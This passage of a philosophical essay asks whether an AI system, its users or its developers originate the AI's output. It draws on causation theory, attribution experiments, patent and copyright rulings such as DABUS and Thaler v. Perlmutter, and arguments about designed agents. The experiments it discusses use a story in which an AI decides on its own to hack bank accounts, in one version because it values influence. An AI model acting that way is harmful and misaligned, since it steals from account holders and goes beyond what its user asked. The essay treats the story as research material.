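Tierney and Glick also consider the idea that sourcehood comes in degrees. They find it plausible on its face but argue that it would defeat Deery and Nahmias's reply to the argument about free will, because a manipulated person would then be as much a source of an act as an ordinary person. This problem does not arise in the pump case, where it seems sensible to say that the designer and B each contributed to some degree.

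In another example from Tierney and Glick, a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole may have the more stable connection to the crash, but the driver is still to blame. So the causal source of a result need not be the one who should answer for it, or even an agent. If B's process is the causal source of the ribs, that counts against the claim that the engineers determined the shape, but it doesn't make B an author.

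### Free and deliberate acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took a different approach in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) explains that they argued courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary life. One distinction is between an event's causes and the other conditions it needed. A fire needs oxygen, but we normally say that the dropped match caused it.

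Their two main principles are that we tend to pick out as causes things that are unusual in the circumstances and things that people freely choose to do. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that recent psychology experiments support both principles and can help make them more precise.

The principle about choice limits how far back we trace a result. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are about to die out, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the fire destroys a forest. The second person caused the destruction, and we don't trace it back to the person who threw the cigarette. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, we would trace the destruction back to the cigarette. The breeze would be just as necessary to the result as the petrol, but it isn't a free and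 deliberate act.

The tool argument requires a reason to stop tracing causes at the engineers, and this principle provides one. We don't trace the housing back to the engineers' parents and teachers, because the engineers acted freely and deliberately. If B's work is more like the breeze than the petrol, nothing later in the chain stops us from tracing the housing to a human.

But a defender who uses the principle has to give up step 2 as it stands, because the engineers' parents started a chain that led to the housing, yet on this principle they did not cause it. The principle may also identify the wrong human as the cause. The engineer who typed the request for a housing acted freely and deliberately after other engineers had built A. If that act breaks the chain, the engineer who typed the request caused the design and the people who built A did not, even though that engineer never made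 a deliberate choice about ribs.

### What an AI system would need

B's design work would break the chain in the same way only if it counted as free, deliberate and informed. Even people don't always meet these conditions. Someone who acts under a serious threat or by mistake, or who is a small child, usually doesn't break the chain, so we trace the result back to whoever made the threat, caused the mistake or sent the child.

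B would probably come closest to acting deliberately. It compares flat walls with ribbed ones and chooses the ribbed ones because the flat walls bulge. Whether this is a real choice depends on whether B has intentions or only a process that produces similar results. To be informed, B would need to know the relevant facts, such as whether the pump is for a garden fountain or a dialysis machine. An engineer could supply many of those facts in the request, although critics will doubt that B understands them.

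The hardest condition is freedom, which requires at a minimum that B be able to turn down the request or pursue a different design for reasons of its own. A model that can refuse meets part of this condition, but its developers may have trained it to refuse in just those cases. Upbringing also shapes what people are willing to do, so the fact that a model was trained can't settle whether it is free without some account of which influences take away freedom.

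Even if B met all three conditions, the person who made the request might still be responsible. Someone who pays for a murder is guilty even though the killer acts freely, and a company that commissions a dangerous pump from a human designer may be held responsible for it. In both cases, a second agent also caused the result.

Hart and Honoré thought that an extraordinary coincidence can also break the causal chain, so B's work could break it without being a free act. If someone knocks a man down and a tree happens to fall on him as he lies there and kills him, the attacker caused his bruises but not his death. Similarly, if B produced a bizarre flaw through a one-in-a-billion combination of events, we might not trace it back to the engineers. B would not be responsible for it either, just as the tree is not responsible for the death.

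The principle is therefore better suited to deciding who is responsible for a result than to finding where its content came from. The breeze doesn't interrupt the chain from the cigarette to the burned forest, yet it may have determined which trees burned. Similarly, B could fall far short of a free and deliberate act and still determine that the housing would have ribs.

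## How people assign cause between users, developers and AI

If courts take their idea of a cause from ordinary life, as Hart and Honoré thought, then how ordinary people decide who caused a result involving an AI system matters. Psychologists can study this by giving people a short story and asking how far each party caused the outcome. The answers show how people use the word "cause", but they can't settle who originated something, because most people could be wrong about that and the researchers have usually decided who thought of what when they wrote the story.

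### The bank-hacking story

Carro and the psychologist David Lagnado ran five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. In most versions of their story, an AI system that millions of people use hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Investigators trace the hack to a conversation between the system and a user named Henry Brown.

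Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. Each party had its own scale, so a participant could give both Brown and the AI a 90.

In Study 1, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and Brown 42. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

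Study 2 compared the paper's three levels of AI agency, which depend on who chooses the goal and the means. Each participant read one version:

- **Low AI agency:** Brown told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at Zonda.
- **Medium AI agency:** Brown asked only for money, as in Study 1, and the AI decided to hack.
- **High AI agency:** Brown merely told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI, which had come to treat influence as valuable, decided to accumulate money and to get it by hacking.

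The paper lists 54, 56 and 52 people in these groups, which add up to 162, but it reports 159 participants in total. The table gives the average causal ratings from this study and the three that followed.

| Study | Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brown chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | |
| 2 | Brown chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 51 | 80 | |
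| 2 | The AI chose the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | |
| 3 | The AI ordered the hack, Brown carried it out | 84 | 56 | |
| 3 | The AI asked for money, Brown chose to hack | 93 | 27 | |
| 4 | Brown ordered the hack, with a developer added | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| 4 | The AI chose the means, with a developer added | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | Brown ordered the hack, with the AI in two parts | 89 | 52 and 57 | |
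| 5 | The AI chose the means, with the AI in two parts | 25 | 69 and 78 | |

When the AI chose the means, its rating overtook Brown's. When it also chose the goal, the ratings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This fits poorly with the view of Samuel and Popa, who put great weight on the human source of a machine's goals. If ordinary people agreed with them, Brown's rating should have fallen sharply once the goal was no longer his. It had plenty of room to fall, although the AI's rating was already near the top of the scale and could not have risen much.

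However, the experiment doesn't isolate the choice of means, because the means were a crime. In the low-agency version, Brown is a "malicious user" who orders a theft. In the medium version, he makes an innocent request, so both the choice of method and the wrongdoing shift from him to the AI. People may have been responding mainly to who did wrong. A better test would have an AI choose between ribs and a double wall for a pump housing, since neither choice is morally wrong.

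### Swapping the human and the AI

In Study 3 the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Participants rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI, both when the AI had ordered the hack and when it had only told him to make money quickly. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these groups, but the averages in its text and tables differ by at most about two points.

Across the two studies, people gave the human higher ratings than the AI in the same role. Brown was rated 82 to the AI's 56 as the one who ordered the hack, and 84 to 62 as the one who carried out such an order. So the ratings depend partly on whether the party is a human or an AI, not just on what it did. Even so, an AI that chose the means was rated much higher than a human who had only asked for money.

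When everyone in a causal chain is human, people usually assign more causality and blame to the person who carries out the harm than to the person who ordered it. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, found this consistently across four studies that used stories in which one person instructs another to harm a victim, as in a contract killing. The result held even when the researchers added a later, more direct cause of the harm.

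The pattern reverses when an AI follows an explicit order. Carro and Lagnado compared their results with earlier work by the same group, and suggest that people may see an obedient AI as a mechanism that reliably passes the order on, whereas a human can depart from instructions. The participants seem to have shared roughly the intuition behind the tool argument, but they applied it only when the human had specified the means.

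Other earlier research on machines gave mixed results. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants gave a human partner an average causal score of 4.08 and a robot partner 3.42, but the overall differences between human, robot and computer partners were not statistically significant. According to *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people tend to blame artificial agents less than humans but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

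### Adding the developer

Study 4 added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The paper's main text mistakenly prints Study 5's results under Study 4, but the appendix has the correct Study 4 results.

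Participants rated the developer a major cause in both versions (78 and 82). These ratings did not differ significantly from Brown's when he had ordered the hack, or from the AI's when it had chosen the means. People were therefore willing to trace the result past the user to the developer. But the developer was at fault in both versions, so it is unclear whether a careful developer would have been rated nearly as high just for building the system.

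Carro and Lagnado also conclude, on thin evidence, that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI. Brown's causal rating fell only in the version where the AI chose the means, from 51 in Study 2 to 38 (p = .040). The AI's rating also fell, from 80 to 73. That drop was not significant by itself, but it did not differ significantly from Brown's.

Study 2's story also included Brown's political campaign, which gave him a motive, and Study 4's did not. Study 1's story had neither the campaign nor a developer, and Brown's rating there was 42, only slightly above the 38 in Study 4.

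In Study 4, the causal ratings did not follow the but-for test. When Brown had ordered the hack, participants put the likelihood of the losses at 59 without him and 24 without the AI. By that measure, the AI made much more difference, yet they gave Brown a causal rating of 86 and the AI 54. So knowing that there would be no pump housing without its engineers doesn't tell us how strongly ordinary people would call them its cause.

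### Splitting the AI into parts

Study 5 divided the AI into a language model, which turned Brown's request into a series of steps, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and carried out the transfers. When Brown had ordered the hack, participants rated the two parts similarly. When he had asked only for money, they gave the tool 78 and the language model 69, a statistically significant difference.

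This result shows why a causal rating is a poor guide to where an idea came from. In the story, the language model interpreted the vague request and directed the tool to hack the accounts. Someone looking for the source of the hacking idea would presumably start with the language model, but participants gave the higher rating to the tool, which was nearer the losses. If people judge machine parts by how close they are to the result, they might say that the housing was caused by whatever software drew its final shape.

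Brown's rating dropped to 25 in this version, although he had made the same request as before. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the components and leave less for the human. The missing campaign could explain part of the drop, but 25 is also well below the 42 from Study 1. They also report that splitting the AI reduced the system's own rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the language model's score alone, and the two parts average about 74.

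### When nobody knows who decided

Unlike Carro and Lagnado's participants, the 1,801 people in the four experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) were not told exactly who had decided what. They read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as lending customers more than they could repay. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two members.

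Participants consistently assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by roughly 7 to 14 points. In one experiment, participants who imagined being on the team rated their own responsibility at 59 when working with an AI and 48 when working with a colleague. This is surprising because people are usually quick to shift blame away from themselves. The effect also appeared when the mistake was a minor filing error.

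Participants thought the human had more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague. Statistically, this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured perceived autonomy. People seem to assume that the human made the decisions unless they learn otherwise, which would fit Brown's lower ratings once the story made clear that the AI had chosen to hack.

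People can also shift responsibility from the human to the AI gradually as the AI's involvement increases. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement and rated responsibility from 1 to 7. The human's average rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Unlike in the bank story, the ratings continued to change between moderate and high involvement. But the scenarios also differed in how much authority the human had to intervene, so they don't show the effect of handing over the goal alone.

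Workplace evidence is mixed. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research in which human workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. Calling a system an employee may suggest it has the autonomy that Nyilasy's participants assumed AI lacked.

### Credit for good results

These stories are all about harm or mistakes, but the pump housing works, so credit for useful results is a closer comparison. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, who imagined writing something with either an AI system or a colleague. They assigned authorship on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 (the participant was the sole author) to +3 (the partner was the sole author).

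Participants gave a partner more credit for contributing content, such as new ideas, than for improving form, such as grammar and clarity (averages of −1.03 and −1.94). They generally gave an AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. For writing the whole text, for example, the AI scored 2.05 and the colleague 2.70. The gap was small and not statistically significant for adding new ideas, the contribution most relevant to origin.

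The survey is also relevant to Calderonio's start button. Participants gave less credit to an AI that wrote a complete text on request (1.85) than to one that did so without being asked (2.48). But a score of 1.85 still corresponds to making the AI the primary author and only acknowledging the person who made the request, so these participants apparently did not think that starting the process made that person the author. They all had experience with generative AI, and nearly a third developed, designed or studied it at work, so other people might answer differently.

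In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues also compared using a model with writing unaided, in an experiment across four countries. Participants rated how much credit a character called Robin deserved for a helpful blog post that Robin skims and publishes. Using a standard language model reduced Robin's credit by about 25 points out of 100 in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. When the model had been further trained on Robin's own writing, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant.

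The result for the personalised model suggests that people care whose work shaped the content. That would support tracing the housing's ribs to the designers in B's training data if B had copied their work. But participants may instead have been rewarding the effort Robin had put into the earlier writing.

People show a similar pattern when they decide what to pay. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, asked people what they would pay a graphic designer for an advertisement that would take about an hour. The average offer was $33 if the designer was going to use AI and $47 if AI wasn't mentioned. Across 11 studies, two of them with real gig workers and real payments, people paid less for AI-assisted work. Further tests indicated that they thought the workers deserved less credit. They may just have expected the designer to do less, so the result doesn't show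 that they thought the AI had originated the advertisement.

People who work with an AI may also misjudge what it contributed. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants rated who had done more of the creative thinking behind an idea, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. Even in a one-shot condition where the model led, the average was about 40, slightly on the human side. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of joint work but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users don't always notice. An engineer could therefore sincerely claim a design as their own when its details came mostly from B.

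### Calling it a tool or an agent

How an AI is described can change how people assign responsibility. In an earlier experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, while others read about an AI artist with humanlike qualities. The second group assigned the AI more responsibility.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tested whether grammar changes how people assign responsibility. Participants read that a system called "Dr. A.I." had given dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital. Two versions of the story described the same events, but one was worded to present the AI as the agent and the other to present it as an instrument. The wording affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI and its creators. Survey answers about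 who is responsible for what "the tool" produced may therefore partly reflect the wording of the question.

People can also call an AI a tool without accepting the tool argument's conclusion. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an earlier study about drivers who consulted a navigation aid. Participants strongly agreed that AI assistants were just tools, but still held them partly responsible for the drivers' successes and failures, which they did not do for an aid without AI. They gave the assistants more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. So someone who calls B "just a tool" may still give it some credit for the housing.

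## How patent, copyright and liability law treat machine output

A patent application has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested this requirement by filing applications around the world for things he says his AI systems invented by themselves. The judgments show how courts respond when pressed on where a machine's output came from.

### Conception

In US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets out the test that courts use for conception. The person must have formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution rather than a general goal or research plan, and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive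 research.

The engineer who asked model B for a pump housing had a goal, a pressure and a weight limit, but nobody had a settled idea of the ribs until B returned its drawing. If a human colleague had come up with the ribs in response to the same request, the colleague would be their inventor, so the engineer probably didn't conceive them. If that is right, and if conception requires a mind and B doesn't have one, the ribs have no inventor.

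### The DABUS applications

In 2018 Thaler filed UK patent applications for a food or drink container and for a light beacon that attracts attention in emergencies. He said that DABUS, an AI system he owned, had invented both.

The American case reached the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022. The judges relied on the Patent Act, which calls inventors "individuals", and so avoided the "abstract inquiry into the nature of invention" that they said the case might seem to need (opinion reproduced in Borel, 2022, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, Thaler v. Vidal*). They took "individuals" to mean human beings and found nothing to suggest that Congress meant anything else (Alston & Bird, 2022, *Patent Case Summaries*).

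British judges reached the same result by similar reasoning. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that an inventor must be a natural person. The courts assumed Thaler's account of the facts was true because the patent office had no power to question it. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS generated the inventions.

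He wrote that, on the assumed facts, DABUS "created or generated" the technical advances on its own, but he concluded that it did not "devise" any invention. He chose "created or generated" to avoid prejudging the legal question. Something can therefore generate a new container without devising it in the Act's sense, and on the assumed facts the container's shape came from DABUS.

Thaler also claimed the patents as the owner of DABUS. He relied partly on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing can own what it produces, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court refused to extend this doctrine to inventions because they are not tangible property. An employer can own an employee's invention under the Act, but the employee is still its inventor.

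The judges added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool".

### The German ruling and its sequels

Germany's highest civil court considered that alternative in the German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024). The German patent office had rejected his application because it named DABUS as the inventor. On appeal to the Federal Patent Court, Thaler offered four ways to describe the container's origin:

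1. DABUS was the inventor.
2. The application did not need to name an inventor.
3. Thaler was the inventor, but the description would state that DABUS had created the invention.
4. Thaler was the inventor, and had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

The court accepted only the last. It held that a person can be an inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if the contribution was not inventive by itself. An applicant can therefore name a human even if the applicant believes the AI made the main contribution. The judges did not decide whether building or owning the system would be enough, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as choosing training data, starting the search or selecting among the results.

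The court did say that, according to current science, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This factual claim resembles the first step of the tool argument. The court cited legal commentary for it, the latest from 2023, but no tests of DABUS. Even if the claim is correct, preparing a system falls far short of originating the solutions it finds. The court also noted that the patent office doesn't generally check whether the named inventor is the right one, so it accepted Thaler's wording without finding that he had invented the container.

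Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. He said he had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and that a person who had received the same training would count as the inventor. This is Turing's argument about the teacher and the pupil, and Thaler lost because of it. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court judge held that the statement clearly identified DABUS, not Thaler, as the deviser. He declined to say how much a human must contribute to an AI-generated invention.

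The same judgment summarises a Swiss ruling from June 2025 that went further than the German one. The Swiss court held that Thaler was an inventor because he had supplied DABUS with data and training and had recognised its product as an invention. For much the same inventions, Thaler is an inventor in Switzerland, may call himself one in Germany and has failed to qualify in Britain. The difference comes from the statutes and from what Thaler wrote on the forms, not from how the machine works.

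The patent office's lawyer told the UK Supreme Court that nobody would have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. A patent register is therefore weak evidence of who devised an invention. It may already credit some AI-generated designs to people who only requested and approved them.

### AI as an instrument

The USPTO issued its current guidance on 28 November 2025, replacing a version from February 2024. The earlier version applied to people working with AI a test for joint inventors, under which each person must have made a significant contribution. The new guidance restricts that test to cases with several human contributors. If one person worked with an AI system, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention.

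The Patent Office describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. Rich and Borella (2025), writing for patent lawyers, point out that both versions of its guidance rely on the same court decisions. They attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The Office therefore based the word "instruments" on existing case law and a change of policy, not on new evidence about what the systems do.

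The guidance also supports the tool argument less than it seems to. The Office says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools, but the tool argument rests on the premise that a tool originates nothing. And even if B counts as an instrument, the engineer must have conceived the housing to be its inventor.

To patent a new plant, including one developed with AI, the Office requires a person to have contributed to its creation, as well as noticing that it was unique and reproducing it. If the same reasoning holds for pumps, an engineer who merely sees that B's ribs are clever hasn't invented them. In practice, the Office presumes that applicants have named the right inventors, so the engineer's application might well succeed anyway.

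### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler brought a parallel case about copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

The federal appeals court based its decision on the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the Act, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow and children can inherit certain rights, and an owner must sign to transfer a copyright. The judges accepted that none of these provisions is decisive by itself. For example, married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though they could not own their copyrights. But the judges thought the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

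Thaler cited a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". The court replied that it had to determine how Congress used the word, and that a machine can't be an author in that sense. Thaler would therefore have lost even if everyone had agreed that the Creativity Machine originated the picture.

Parts of the opinion sound like findings about machines. The judges wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything", and they quoted a 1978 report by a commission that Congress had set up to study copyright and new technology. The commission called the computer "an inert instrument, capable of functioning only when activated" by a human, and said it does only what someone directs it to do. The first claim matches Calderonio's start button, and the second matches Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine. But the judges used the report as evidence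 of what Congress understood by "author" in the 1970s. The report supports that point well, though it is poor evidence about a model that acquired its abilities through training.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. This is the part of the case closest to the tool argument, but the appeals court did not consider it because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court gave no reasons. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

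### Prompts and control

Most users of AI want the copyright for themselves, not for the machine. The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright covers AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that merely providing prompts isn't enough. People can hold copyright in their own text, or in a creative arrangement or modification of what the AI produced.

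The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) describes one of the US Copyright Office's examples, an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture included what the user had asked for, but the user had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It limited this conclusion to generally available technology, so the answer might be different for a system that reliably followed very detailed instructions.

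The Office asks about content dependence, and its answer goes against the tool argument. Under that argument, the user is the originator of the whole picture because they chose the purpose and started the process.

Shyamkrishna Balganesh argued in 2017 that authorship depends on a human having caused the work. But-for causation, which counts anyone without whom the work would not exist, includes too many people to settle who the author is. Deciding which human causes copyright should reward takes a further judgment, which depends on what copyright is for.

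Daniel Gervais asks more narrowly whether a human is the proximate cause of whatever makes the work original. He must mean "proximate" in the legal sense, because the nearest cause of an AI picture is always the model's run. Under this test, the user might get credit for the cat's robe if dressing a cat that way was a creative choice, but not for its pose. The test could give the tool argument some support when a person works out the creative features in detail and the model only renders them.

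*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) argues that a prompt is more like an "initial condition in a stochastic system" than an instruction. The same request for a seascape in Turner's style can produce countless different pictures, depending on the random seed. Elmahjub concludes that the model breaks the causal link between what the human intended and what the picture expresses, so the raw output should be in the public domain.

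A more defensible version of the objection is that a short prompt determines too little of the picture. "Severs" is too strong, since the cat wears a robe only because somebody asked for one. Randomness isn't the main problem, because with a fixed seed the same prompt could produce the same cat every time, and the user still wouldn't have chosen its pose.

Repeated prompting makes the question harder. Elmahjub reports that the Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* even though Allen had used more than 600 prompts. Choosing one picture out of 600 supplies a little over nine bits of information, far less than a picture contains. But Allen could also revise his prompt after seeing each result, so he probably had much more influence over the picture than someone who typed a single line.

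British copyright law assigns an author to a computer-generated work without requiring anyone to decide who thought of its contents. As Elmahjub notes, a 1988 statute treats the author as whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. The government has since expressed doubt about how well this rule fits modern AI.

### Abbott's case for machine inventors

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has represented Thaler in several of these cases, thinks the law should recognise machine invention, but he doesn't want machines to own patents. He and Thaler's other lawyers argued in the UK Supreme Court that the patent should go to the machine's owner.

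One argument for granting patents on machine-made inventions is that, although patents can't motivate a machine like DABUS, they can motivate the people who pay to build and run it. The D.C. Circuit answered the equivalent argument about copyright by saying that people can already claim rights in works they make with AI's help. This is a good reply where the person contributed enough to qualify, but it doesn't help a company whose engineer typed one line and got back a valuable housing design, the kind of case that worries Abbott.

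The other argument is about accuracy. Elmahjub reports that Abbott and a co-author want the law to recognise AI authorship, with a legal surrogate holding the rights, to avoid "elaborate fictions". If the engineer can get a patent only by claiming to have conceived the ribs, the law encourages a false claim. Elmahjub replies that it makes no sense to give rights to something that can't bargain, license or testify, but this objection is much weaker if the owner holds the rights.

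Lord Justice Birss, a British appeal judge, agreed that DABUS could not legally be an inventor, but he would have let Thaler's applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who or what he believed had made the inventions. The other judges disagreed with him about letting the applications proceed.

Only the argument from accuracy depends on who originated the invention. A legislature that wanted more investment in AI could give patents to the owners of AI systems even if it thought machines never originate anything. The UK Supreme Court treated whether the law should protect machine-made advances as a policy question and did not decide it.

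### California's AB 316

In liability cases, a court usually has to decide who pays for a harm, whether or not anyone invented anything. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this section, if a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

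Suppose B's pump housing bursts and floods a clinic, which sues the company that used B to design the housing. The company can't escape liability by saying that B chose the ribs by itself. In effect, the statute stops defendants from treating the AI's choice as the kind of free act that Hart and Honoré thought could break a causal chain. But the company can still present evidence that a frozen pipe caused the burst, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the clinic shared the fault because it ran the pump at twice the permitted pressure.

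Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition doesn't make the company automatically liable. If the clinic sues for negligence, it must still show that the company failed to take ordinary care, for example by not testing the housing. Part of the responsibility gap therefore remains, since the maker of Matthias's lift could still argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

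A jury could believe that B came up with the ribs entirely on its own and still hold the company liable for selling an untested pump. The legislature assigned responsibility by ruling out the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It took no position on whether that can happen or on where a design originates.

### How far the rulings support the tool argument

The rulings are good evidence that the law reserves the titles of inventor and author for humans, but weak evidence about where the content of an AI system's output comes from. No court in these cases examined how DABUS or the Creativity Machine worked and found that a human had supplied the result. The British judges assumed that DABUS had devised the inventions itself and still ruled against Thaler.

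A defender of the tool argument could reply that statutes reflect what people mean by inventing, and that "conception" has long referred to something that happens in a mind. This reply has some merit, because if inventing requires a mind and B doesn't have one, B is not an inventor in the ordinary sense either. But ruling out B doesn't make the engineer the inventor, and an engineer who had only a goal would fail the conception test.

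If courts accepted the tool argument, Thaler should have easily won his cases in his own name, since he built, trained, owned and operated DABUS. The Swiss court came closest to this view, but it also relied on the fact that he recognised the output as an invention. The UK Supreme Court held that owning the machine gave him no right to a patent, and the US Copyright Office won't treat someone as an author merely for writing a prompt. So courts and agencies often accept the tool argument's premise that the machine is not the originator, but reject its inference that the human behind the machine must be.

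## Whether being designed prevents an agent from originating anything

Even if model B's own design process settled on the ribs, a defender of the tool argument can say that B is itself a product, and that whatever it comes up with belongs to the people who made it that way. This idea underlies the last two steps of the argument, that anything that acts only because something else set it going is a tool, and that a tool originates nothing. Philosophers have mostly examined the idea by asking whether an agent designed by someone else can be morally responsible. Their answers apply to the pump housing only to the extent that originating a design requires the same things as deserving blame for one.

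### Engineered values

Arguments against responsible robots usually pick a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, emotion or the ability to reflect on their values. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next model. To avoid this reply, Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), grant the robot every capacity that a moral agent needs. They argue that it would still not be responsible, because engineers gave it its values, so it would lack autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-government. Their *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) defends the same view and adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

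The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory that autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present state of mind. In one of Mele's examples, Ann, a philosopher, happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and, on reflection, fully endorses her new values. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds now match in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how each came to have her values.

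Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in much the same position as Beth. Beth had earlier values for the brainwashers to erase and a new robot does not, but Mele's theory covers both cases. On his account, a value is compelled if the agent can't get rid of it, even indirectly, and did not arrange to be stuck with it. An agent could have such values from the start, for example if a devil created it with them.

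Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning from experience doesn't solve the problem, because a robot needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. Engineers supply that objective, for example as a reward function to maximise. It guides everything the robot learns afterwards, and the robot apparently can't drop it. They contrast the robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot changing in this way.

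The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The son presumably gave up his father's values because of something he couldn't discard so easily, such as a horror of causing pain. Hakli and Mäkelä can't dismiss this just because no engineer put it there, since they accept that a value can be compelled without any agent as its source. Their case therefore depends on how much of itself a robot can revise, which may vary between systems. It is also uncertain which value B would be unable to discard. The scores in B's training shaped its weights, but the finished model may not be pursuing high scores when it designs a housing.

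### The designed embryo

Mele's zygote case takes place in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out how to arrange the atoms of a zygote, or fertilised egg, so that it will grow into a person who brings the event about, and she creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, is never brainwashed and grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a particular act is best and does it, and the event follows.

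Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote does.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

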